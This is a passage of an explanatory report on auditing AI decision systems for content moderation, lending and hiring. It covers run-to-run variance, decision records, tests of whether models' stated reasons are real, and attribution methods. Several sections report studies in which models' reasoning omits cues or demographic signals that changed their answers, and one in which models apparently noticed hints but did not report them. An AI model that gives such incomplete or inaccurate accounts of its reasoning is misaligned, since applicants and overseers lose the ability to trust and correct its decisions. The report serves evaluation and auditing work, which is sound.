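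Splitting the decision into questions can also reduce accuracy. Paschalides and colleagues compared direct verdicts with verdicts built from component questions across ten models. On three of their datasets, the questions significantly improved the result in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. GPT-6 Sol did equally well either way on HateCheck, but its score on the posts from Twitter and Gab fell from 0.776 to 0.720 with the questions. One small model caught 76% of the hateful texts in HateCheck with direct verdicts but 17% with the questions, because a single wrong "no" blocks a removal. The researchers had no correct answers for the individual questions and warn against treating the models' answers as verified reasons for sanctions.

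*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports that adding fixed rules to a system for policy and compliance decisions raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%. The effect depended strongly on the task, so the paper recommends using rules selectively.

Rules are also less flexible, since they cover only the exceptions someone wrote down. The rule above would remove a comedian's post that reclaims a slur aimed at her own group, even if the policy team would want to allow it. The model should therefore be able to return "unclear" or "none of these", and the software should send such cases to a person.

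### Interpretable models without a generative step

The deployer can also leave out the language model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasoned that if a separate explanation matched a complex model perfectly, nobody would need the model. Such explanations must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

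Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful, structured fields. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

Her argument is strongest for ordinary consumer loans, where the data is already numerical and a scorecard shows the reasons for a refusal. A lender that replaces the scorecard with a language model should at least be able to show that the new model predicts repayment much better. An interpretable model can still be unfair or use wrong data, but the error is easy to see. Its main weakness is that it can't account for information its fields leave out, such as a hospital stay that explains three missed payments.

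In moderation, the evidence is mixed for the obvious objection to Rudin, that meaning doesn't fit into fixed fields. Paschalides and colleagues trained a simple model that adds up weights for words and strings of characters. It sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal slightly better than GPT-6 Sol (0.639 against 0.604), but it had learned from labels for the same collection of posts. The study's two trained classifiers transferred poorly to other collections, losing up to 54 points out of 100. A platform that changed its policy would need thousands of new labels. Adding up weights also treats a slur much the same whether the writer endorses or condemns it, which is the mistake keyword filters make.

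*xList-Hate* (2026) uses a language model to answer a checklist about the post, then a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no branches, to turn the answers into a verdict. Anyone can follow the path a post took through the tree. But the tree learned its branches from labelled examples, so the path may not correspond to any clause in the policy that the platform could cite.

Large platforms can sensibly use a fast classifier to scan everything, then ask the factual questions only about the posts it proposes to remove. The rule then determines each removal, and the cost stays manageable. The classifier still determines which posts get examined, perhaps for reasons nobody knows, so auditors have to test it separately.

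### When the verdict changes between runs

Suppose the platform uses a policy classifier that reasons before it gives a verdict. The classifier removed the post about the bus, the woman complained, and an engineer then ran the same prompt 20 more times with the same settings. The verdict was "remove" in 13 runs and "keep" in 7.

The engineer can report those numbers, but they don't establish that the classifier usually answers "remove". The 95% confidence interval for the true removal rate runs from about 43% to 82%. A classifier equally likely to give either verdict would produce at least 13 removals in 20 runs about 13% of the time.

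The 65% estimates how often this model, with this prompt and these settings, returns "remove", not the probability that the post breaks the policy. The post falls under the exception, and would still do so if the classifier had returned "remove" 20 times. Models can repeat errors this consistently. When Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the 7 cases it had got wrong, all 70 answers were wrong.

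The platform also can't simply say that it removed the post because of the slur. The slur was there in all 20 runs, including the 7 that ended in "keep". It may well explain why removal was a serious possibility, and the engineer could test that by deleting it from the post. But whether a particular run ended in "remove" also depended on chance, so any such test needs a baseline for how much decisions ordinarily vary between runs. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines whether the way people write affects how AI systems decide their complaints. To provide this baseline, it had two systems decide 36 versions of each of 100 complaints a second time.

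The reruns also produce 20 new reasoning traces, and some of the 13 that favour removal will sound better than others. The platform must not pick the most convincing one for its reply to the woman, because only the trace from the original run came before the actual removal. If nobody saved that trace, it cannot be recovered.

A majority vote makes the outcome more repeatable. If a single run returns "remove" 65% of the time, the majority of three runs will be "remove" 72% of the time, and the majority of nine 83%. In this case "remove" is the wrong answer, so voting makes the error more consistent. Setting the temperature to 0 has a similar drawback, because it makes a close call look settled.

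Platforms would do better to decide in advance what counts as a close call and send those posts to a person. The probability the model gives for its label may not identify them, because a model that reasons first has often reached its conclusion before it outputs the label. Arbiter, for example, gave "unsafe" an average probability of 0.99 on the unsafe prompts it caught. Running the model several times on the same post is more informative, and a platform could reserve this for appeals and for severe penalties such as closing an account.

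Factual questions make disagreement between runs easier to resolve. The 20 runs might all agree that the post contains a slur, refers to a protected group and quotes someone, but split 13 to 7 on whether the writer condemns the word. The reviewer then knows which question to settle and can do so by reading the post once.

### What to record

The deployer should save the following entries as it makes each decision. The entries are written for a platform that has adopted the factual questions and runs them 20 times in serious cases.

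| Record | Example for the post about the bus | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's exact version number | Whether the model has changed since |
| Policy version | Hate speech policy, text of 3 November | Whether the policy in the prompt matched the published one |
| Prompt | The full instruction, policy and questions | Whether somebody had added or dropped a line |
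| Input | The post and any account details sent with it | Whether the user's bio could have played a part |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, number of runs | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |
| Threshold | Remove at 18 or more of 20; human review from 3 to 17 | Whether the platform followed its own rule |
| Output | Every answer, verdict and reasoning trace | Which answer decided the case |
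| Human action | Who reviewed it, what she opened, how long she took, what she changed | Whether the human review was meaningful |

A product name is not enough to identify the model. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no announced change of version. A later change could make the results worse. If the provider offers no fixed version, the deployer can rerun a standard set of test cases every week and keep the results, which will at least show roughly when the model's behaviour changed.

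A decision can be wrong even when its record is complete. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report that one version of their system was right only 53.8% of the time, yet scored perfectly on the completeness of its audit records and the precision of its citations. The records are still worth having because a reviewer can use them to find which step went wrong.

These records also contain personal data, sometimes including the post a user wanted to delete, so the deployer needs a reason to keep them and a date for erasing them. In the EU, users have six months to complain about moderation decisions, so in practice the deployer needs to keep the records at least that long. Colorado's new law sets a three-year minimum for compliance records.

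## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A saved record of everything a model wrote about a decision does not show whether the stated reasons are the real ones. To find out, the deployer must change something, run the model again and compare the results. This method works for both reasoning traces and self-explanations, which are a model's own accounts of why it gave an output. It can reveal that an explanation is false or incomplete, but it cannot prove that one is complete, because nobody can test every detail of an input.

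### Planting a cue

To look for omissions, the tester runs each question with and without a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a note that a user believes the answer is B. When the cue changes the answer, she checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for newer models that reason before answering. The models' reasoning traces seldom mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, found that conventional models rarely mentioned a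 cue, while reasoning models did so more often, at rates that varied widely with the kind of cue.

How often a model appears to disclose its real reasons depends on which trials the tester counts. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints towards wrong answers in exam questions for 11 models. Without special instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these figures cover every trial, including those where the model answered correctly despite the hint. A faithful explanation can leave out a hint that had no effect, so the 20.7% does not measure how often models disclose a real influence.

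Mehta also tried to raise the rate at which the models reported hints. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Ordering them to report any hint raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. A deployer therefore can't make explanations faithful by adding "list everything that influenced you" to the prompt.

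When Mehta asked the models afterwards, they almost always answered that they had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that they saw it and chose not to report it. Their answers don't establish that, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model may not have noticed it until asked.

A trace can also mention a cue without acknowledging its effect on the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter measure in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's leanings, such as political ones before a question about resettling refugees. Among the answers that followed those leanings, they counted how many had traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer. If answers follow the cue in 50% of cases and the trace acknowledges this in 40% of those, the model follows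 the cue without disclosing it in 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%, of all cases.

All 15 models acknowledged the tailoring less often when the cue arrived through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also acknowledged the tailoring less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes. If a deployer's system fetches a credit file or a user's bio before deciding, testing it with a cue planted in the main prompt may make its explanations look more faithful than they are.

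A test can also put the cue in the model's reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and the models then often left out answers they would normally have given. DeepSeek-R1's later explanations disclosed the inserted reason in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme. A deployer that keeps only the later explanation could therefore lose the only record of the reason.

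Sometimes a cue changes the explanation but not the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. They kept the summaries fixed and showed the true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels at all. They measured how far the explanation shifted towards the label, even when the model still preferred the same summary. An employer could borrow this method by adding "referred by a colleague" to a CV. If the score stays the same but the rationale now praises the candidate's "proven fit", the rationale depends partly on the referral. Tapwal and colleagues report that the shifts were substantial but shrank markedly when the model had to write down its evidence before scoring, without revising it.

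*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to cue tests, reasonably arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and a short one can omit a minor influence without misleading anybody. But a US lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason for refusing credit, so the importance of the omitted factor matters more than the number of omissions.

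*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises the other objection, that newer models are less easily swayed by crude hints, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. When a model ignores a hint such as "a user thinks the answer is B", the test shows that the model is robust to the hint, but not whether its explanations are faithful.

### Editing the reasoning trace

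A tester can also keep the question the same and change the model's written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the removed or corrupted reasoning.

The results varied by task. Cutting the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots was no more accurate than answering directly, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helped. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, possibly because they could more often reach the answer without it.

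Many moderation decisions are closer to the easy science questions than to algebra. For the post about the bus, a tester could delete the sentence in the trace that calls the slur an attack, then let the policy classifier finish several times. If it returns "remove" as often as before, the platform has no evidence that the sentence contributed to the removal. The sentence could still describe the reason correctly, as Lanham and colleagues point out, because a model may write down a reason it would have acted on anyway. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves testers less text to edit.

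### Changing a fact the explanation cites

A deployer can test an explanation that cites a fact. Suppose a benefits office's model recommends refusing a claim and cites the lack of a doctor's letter. A tester first checks that the letter is missing. She then adds one, changes nothing else and runs the model several times. As a control, she repeats the runs with an irrelevant letter of the same length in its place. If only the doctor's letter reverses the recommendation, the stated reason probably mattered.

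In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) found that a control is essential. The "candidates" were possible answers to questions about films and people, not job applicants, and the models were small open ones. When a model rejected an option because its profile lacked a fact, such as a director's date of death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Rastogi also tried both sentences in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned.

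The results were mixed. With three models and four options per question, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options. The strongest result was that, with six options, the irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was in the rejected option's profile than when it was in the other one. Without controls, a tester might have attributed to the stated reason an effect that came partly from making any edit to the profile.

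About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly wrong because the profile contained the information the model had described as missing. A deployer can catch these errors by checking each cited fact against the file, without rerunning the model.

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) automates a similar test for moderation. Its score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1: whether the explanation states a clear verdict, whether the words it quotes affect that verdict, whether it names a protected group, and whether these parts are consistent. To test the quotation, software masks the quoted words and measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.15, the quotation scores 0.80. For posts the model considers harmless, the quotation scores 1 minus the change.

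Accurate models can quote words that barely matter. These are the results for four of the seven models on the HateCheck test cases:

| Model | Quotation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 92.2% |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.75 | 92.7% |
| Gemma-27B | 0.33 | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.16 | 85.3% |

Mistral-7B was right about 85% of the time, but the passages it quoted had little to do with its verdicts. A platform that checked only accuracy would miss this. The models are now old, so the table is more useful for demonstrating the test than for ranking them.

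HateXScore can also be high for the explanation of a wrong decision. Suppose the classifier removes the post about the bus and explains that it contains a slur against an ethnic group. The explanation states a verdict and names the group. If masking the slur lowers the probability by 0.80, the score is (1 + 0.80 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.95. The explanation may well be faithful, since the slur probably did cause the removal, but the score doesn't measure whether the classifier considered exceptions. The platform could add a measure of this by replacing the sentence in which the woman condemns the word with a neutral one. If the probability hardly changes, the classifier gave her condemnation almost no weight.

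Hu and Lee report that their metric agreed with three experienced annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators could not observe what affected the model's verdict, so they had to judge whether the quoted words looked relevant. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the explanation is plausible, and the evidence that it is faithful comes from the masking test.

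### Asking the model what would change its verdict

A tester can ask the model what change to the input would have reversed its verdict, make that change, and submit the new version in a fresh conversation so that the earlier verdict cannot influence the result. She can then try smaller changes to see whether the suggested change was larger than necessary.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that when models are asked what would have changed their decision, they tend to name either a much larger change than necessary or one that is too small. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns €28,000, but would have approved it at €31,000. If the model answers that an income of €100,000 would have been enough, it is right, but the applicant learns almost nothing about how close she came. If it answers €29,000, it is wrong, because it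 would still have refused the loan.

The researchers used three simplified tasks: predicting whether a person had a high income, whether a house was expensive and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so they could run every combination through seven models and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse a prediction, the models almost always found one. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on house prices its changes exceeded the smallest one needed by an average of 42% of the full range. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

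When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often proposed changes too small to work. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of the proposals matched a smallest change exactly. Unstable verdicts do not explain these failures. The researchers tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 50 rewordings of the income question, and 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every rewording.

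In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about larger models. They tested ten open models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each model had to edit the text as little as possible to change its own verdict. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the verdict.

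These findings are compatible. A model can make a negative review positive by replacing "terrible" with "great", but to find the smallest change in income that would alter its decision, it has to identify its own threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived and did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their smallest models also had more room to improve than those in the 2025 study, which found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Both studies used models that are now well behind the most capable ones.

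Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the key evidence before editing. The edits were then smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. A deployer that chose this prompt because its explanations looked sensible would have made them less faithful. Before telling an applicant that a change would reverse a decision, the deployer should test whether it does. Otherwise, the applicant might spend months earning an extra €1,000 that makes no difference.

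### Predicting decisions on new cases

Someone who understands why a model refused one loan application should be better at predicting what it will do with a similar one. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation (predicting the output from the input and the explanation) from counterfactual simulation (predicting the output after a change to the input). Forward simulation is a weak test when the explanation already reveals the model's decision.

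Mayne, Kang and colleagues turned counterfactual simulation into a score:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, usually another model, sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first model will answer in a similar case.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The tester runs the first model on the similar case and checks both predictions.

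The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A gain of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain means they misled the observers overall.

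The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, employees likely to resign and traffic dilemmas. The cases in each pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%.

The researchers called an explanation "highly misleading" when all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2, and in 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

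If the 7% rate also held for a lender that sends 10,000 refusals, about 700 of its letters would mislead readers about how it would treat a similar application. Random variation in the model's answers explains only part of the problem. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% for observers who read its explanations.

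To test whether the explanations helped because they came from the model itself, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. The drop suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But the unrelated models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it may come from describing sensible grounds for the answer.

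Other studies disagree about whether explanations help observers predict a model's behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, used both people and models as observers, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe its findings as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five observer models and found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the observers' predictions. Training the two models to explain themselves better helped the weak observers but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

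### Why the results disagree

The tests measure different things, so one explanation can pass some and fail others. Suppose a model screens job applications mainly by experience, but would have decided 5% of them differently if the applicant had a different name. A rationale that cites only experience would help an observer predict most of the model's decisions, and could get a good NSG. The same rationale would fail a test that changed the name, because it never mentions the name, even though the name affected the decision for 5% of applicants.

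How much an explanation helps also depends on the cases. The pairs that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used had a short list of features, so a brief explanation had a good chance of mentioning one that affected the answer. Even then, the average gain ranged from 6% on the traffic dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that a different mix of tasks may explain why it found no benefit. A long benefits file or an argument on social media contains many more details that could affect the outcome, which probably makes a short explanation less informative.

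A deployer therefore can't rely on a published figure for its own system. It should test its own model and prompt on the kinds of case it handles, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. The test also has to match what the explanation claims. If a notice cites a missing document, the deployer should add the document and rerun the case. If it tells people that their ethnicity played no part, it should vary the signs of ethnicity in the case.

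### Demographic influence that the reasoning leaves out

The most worrying evidence that models leave out their real reasons comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

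The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 CVs where the demographic signal had reversed its decision. None of the reasoning mentioned race or gender. This is consistent with a true disclosure rate of up to about 6%, and some of the reversals may have happened by chance, but the result suggests that reading traces is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software to search for such influences in hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each factor, the software creates pairs of applications that differ only in that respect and runs both through the model under test. It then checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. Finally, it reports the factor if no more than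 30% of the explanations from pairs with different decisions cite it.

All seven models tested showed undisclosed effects. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points and usually favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

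Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. It brought up one racial cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions did not make its decisions fairer. The software also counted a remark that a factor was "irrelevant" as a mention, so an explanation that denied a real influence could still count as disclosing it.

The direction of the bias differs between studies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* found that models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same CV. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs designed for Singapore, and the models favoured CVs that suggested the candidate was a Chinese or Caucasian man. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that names had no overall effect on scores, but did affect them for some combinations of model and job. An employer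 can't assume that its own model favours the same group as in a published study, or any group at all.

A test can falsely indicate discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (2026) ran 41,717 pairwise comparisons of CVs and found that forcing the model to choose one CV from each pair produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. That ratio would normally look like severe discrimination, but the order and format of the options had caused it. Testers should therefore present each pair in both orders and allow a tie, or have the model assess each CV separately.

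Asking for an explanation can also change the decisions, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may increase bias. Karvonen and Marks found that step-by-step reasoning removed a racial difference in one setting, but the difference returned when they told the model to be highly selective. If an employer tests its system without explanations and then turns them on for applicants, the test results may not reflect the decisions applicants receive.

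### A worked name test

In an invented example, an employer has 200 past applications and a model that recommends an interview or a rejection. The employer makes two copies of each application that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests one ethnic group in the first copy and another in the second. The model gives the two copies different recommendations for 18 of the 200 applications.

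The employer should first find out how many of those 18 recommendations would have changed anyway by running the first copies again, unaltered. If 6 of the 200 recommendations change, then about 6 of the 18 differences could be noise, and in those cases the name had no influence to disclose.

The employer should also check the direction of the differences. If 14 of the 18 favour the first name and 4 favour the second, the interview rates differ by 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if both directions were equally common. Here it is about 3%, so the employer has fairly good evidence of bias. A split of 9 to 9 would provide none, even though just as many recommendations had changed.

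Next, the employer reads the explanation for the rejected copy in each of the 18 cases. It has to decide in advance what counts as disclosure. For example, "Ms Okafor has three years' experience" uses the name but does not cite it as a reason. Three of the 18 explanations cite the name as a reason, a disclosure rate of 17%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 39%. If 6 of the differences were noise and all three disclosures came from the other 12, the rate among real effects would be 25%.

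Even this small sample indicates that most of the explanations leave the name out, because the whole interval lies below 50%. It can't distinguish a model that discloses the influence once in 16 cases from one that does so twice in five. The sample needed depends on what the employer wants to know. The table assumes that 9% of recommendations keep changing and that the disclosure rate stays at 17%:

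| Question | Changed recommendations needed | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the disclosure rate below 50%? | 18 | 200 |
| Is it below 30%, the cut-off that Arcuschin and colleagues use? | About 48 | About 530 |
| What is it, to within 5 percentage points? | About 215 | About 2,400 |

For most employers, about 530 applications, plus unchanged reruns, would be enough to show whether anyone can rely on the explanations to reveal the name's influence. An employer with too few applications could pool them with those of other employers that use the same model and prompt for similar jobs.

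If the test finds an effect, removing the names may not be enough to eliminate it. Tan and colleagues found that models could infer ethnicity from the languages on an anonymised CV, and gender from hobbies and activities. Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect when they added membership of a college's alumni network. The employer should repeat the test with those details changed and look for the effect in the recommendations, because the explanations probably won't mention it.

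## Finding reasons by changing inputs and inspecting the model

A deployer can also look for the cause of a decision without relying on what the model wrote about it. The deployer can change the input and see how the output changes, which only requires running the system many times. Or it can examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, which requires a copy of the model. Either way, the deployer is looking for a cause, and finding one doesn't show that the decision was justified.

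### Scoring the parts of an input

The simplest way to score a word's influence is to delete it, run the policy classifier again and record how much the probability changes. This method, called leave-one-out, can miss redundant causes. If a post contains two slurs and either would be enough for removal, deleting one barely changes the probability, so both get scores near zero.

LIME, a widely used attribution method, avoids this by hiding many random combinations of words. It creates perhaps a few hundred versions of the post and records the classifier's probability for each. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one number per word, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. These numbers are the scores, and they describe how the classifier treats this post and close variants of it, not posts in general.

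SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The players here are the parts of the post, and the payoff is the probability that it breaks the policy. Each part's score is the average change in that probability when software adds the part to every possible combination of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S is a combination that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the probability when the classifier sees only S. The scores add up exactly to the difference in probability between the full post and an empty one. Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, since 20 words have more than a million. Software therefore usually tests a sample, or the deployer divides the post into a few phrases, since four phrases have only 16 combinations.

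### Deciding what to explain

To test which words in a prompt affect a chatbot's reply, the deployer first has to turn the reply into a number, whereas a policy classifier can return a probability directly. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a rhyming flyer criticising a minister. The deployer could measure how often the chatbot refuses, how harshly it criticises the minister when it complies, or how similar each new reply is to the original. Which words matter can depend on the measure. Deleting "rhyming" might change every sentence of the flyer when the chatbot complies, without affecting how often it refuses.

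In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) calculate Shapley scores by measuring how similar the model's reply to each combination of inputs is to its original reply. They show that the scores may no longer add up when the model answers the same combination differently on different runs. Saving the first answer and reusing it restores the sum, but that answer may have been unusual. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) instead compares the whole range of replies before and after a small change to the prompt, so the deployer has to run each version many times.

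The same approach works for images. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapted LIME to text generators and to image editors that follow written instructions. In a test with the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editor produced snowy scenes from versions that kept the word "snowing" but not from versions without it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a deployer could use it on a model rented from a provider.

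A generative model's own words complicate attribution because each new word depends on the ones before it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French. When it produces "noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" accounts for the meaning. Nguyen measured attribution on 120 short questions with Integrated Gradients, a method that calculates how sensitive an output is to each word instead of hiding words. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such results that the question hardly mattered.

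The mistake is easy to make with a classifier that reasons before it gives a label. If the reasoning trace contains "this is hate speech", the label will probably be attributed mostly to those words. To find which part of the post led to its removal, a platform should score only the parts of the post and let the model write a new trace for each altered version, because the post affects the label largely through the trace.

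Smaller choices can also change the explanation. When Nguyen measured a word's probability instead of its log probability, the ranking of the prompt's words changed substantially (the rank correlation was 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings). A deployer should therefore record which number it explained, which parts could receive a score and what it kept fixed.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

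Suppose an attribution method singles out the slur in the post about the bus. Two measures test whether the slur really accounts for the classifier's output:

- Comprehensiveness = P(full post) − P(post without the cited words)
- Sufficiency = P(full post) − P(cited words alone)

P is the probability of the label that the classifier gave. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a small difference means that the cited words are nearly enough on their own. These are invented scores for the post:

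| What the classifier sees | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| The full post | 0.92 |
| The post without the slur | 0.35 |
| The slur alone | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The slur was necessary for most of the score and almost enough to produce it alone. Everything the woman wrote around the slur raised the probability from 0.88 to 0.92. If the classifier had applied the exception, the quotation marks and her condemnation should have lowered the probability well below 0.88, so the increase suggests that the condemning context barely affected the score.

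The description of someone shouting abuse may have raised the probability while the condemnation lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. Replacing only the condemning sentence, as suggested for HateXScore, would separate them.

In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for trained hate speech classifiers, using the five highest-scoring words in each post. In English, comprehensiveness was 0.84 and sufficiency was 0.05. In Hindi, they were 0.75 and 0.48, so the five words alone were far from enough to reproduce the classifier's confidence. A notice that quoted only those words would have left out much of what the classifier relied on.

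The researchers could not calculate either measure for language models that they had only prompted for a verdict, because these gave no probabilities. A platform using such a model can instead use the share of runs that end in "remove". With 20 runs of each version, the margin of error would be about 0.24 for the comprehensiveness of 0.57 and about 0.19 for the sufficiency of 0.04. That is precise enough to show that the slur mattered, but not that the context had no effect.

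Both measures also rely on strange inputs. Few users post a single slur and nothing else, so the classifier's response to one may be weak evidence of how it classifies ordinary posts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that a large drop in probability may be due to the oddness of the edited text rather than the importance of the missing words. Replacing the slur with "an insult" leaves a natural post and gives a fairer comparison.

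### Prompt counterfactuals

Attribution scores rank the parts of an input, but they don't state what change would have produced a different result. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search for that change directly. Their method needs a second classifier that checks each output for some property, such as toxicity. It works as follows:

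1. Run the prompt several times and calculate a score from the outputs, such as the share that are toxic.
2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, replace one word of the prompt with underscores and run the new version the same number of times. Repeat this for every word.
3. Report each word whose replacement brings the score below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skip any that contain a combination already found.
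5. Stop after a set number of explanations (five in the experiments) or when time runs out.

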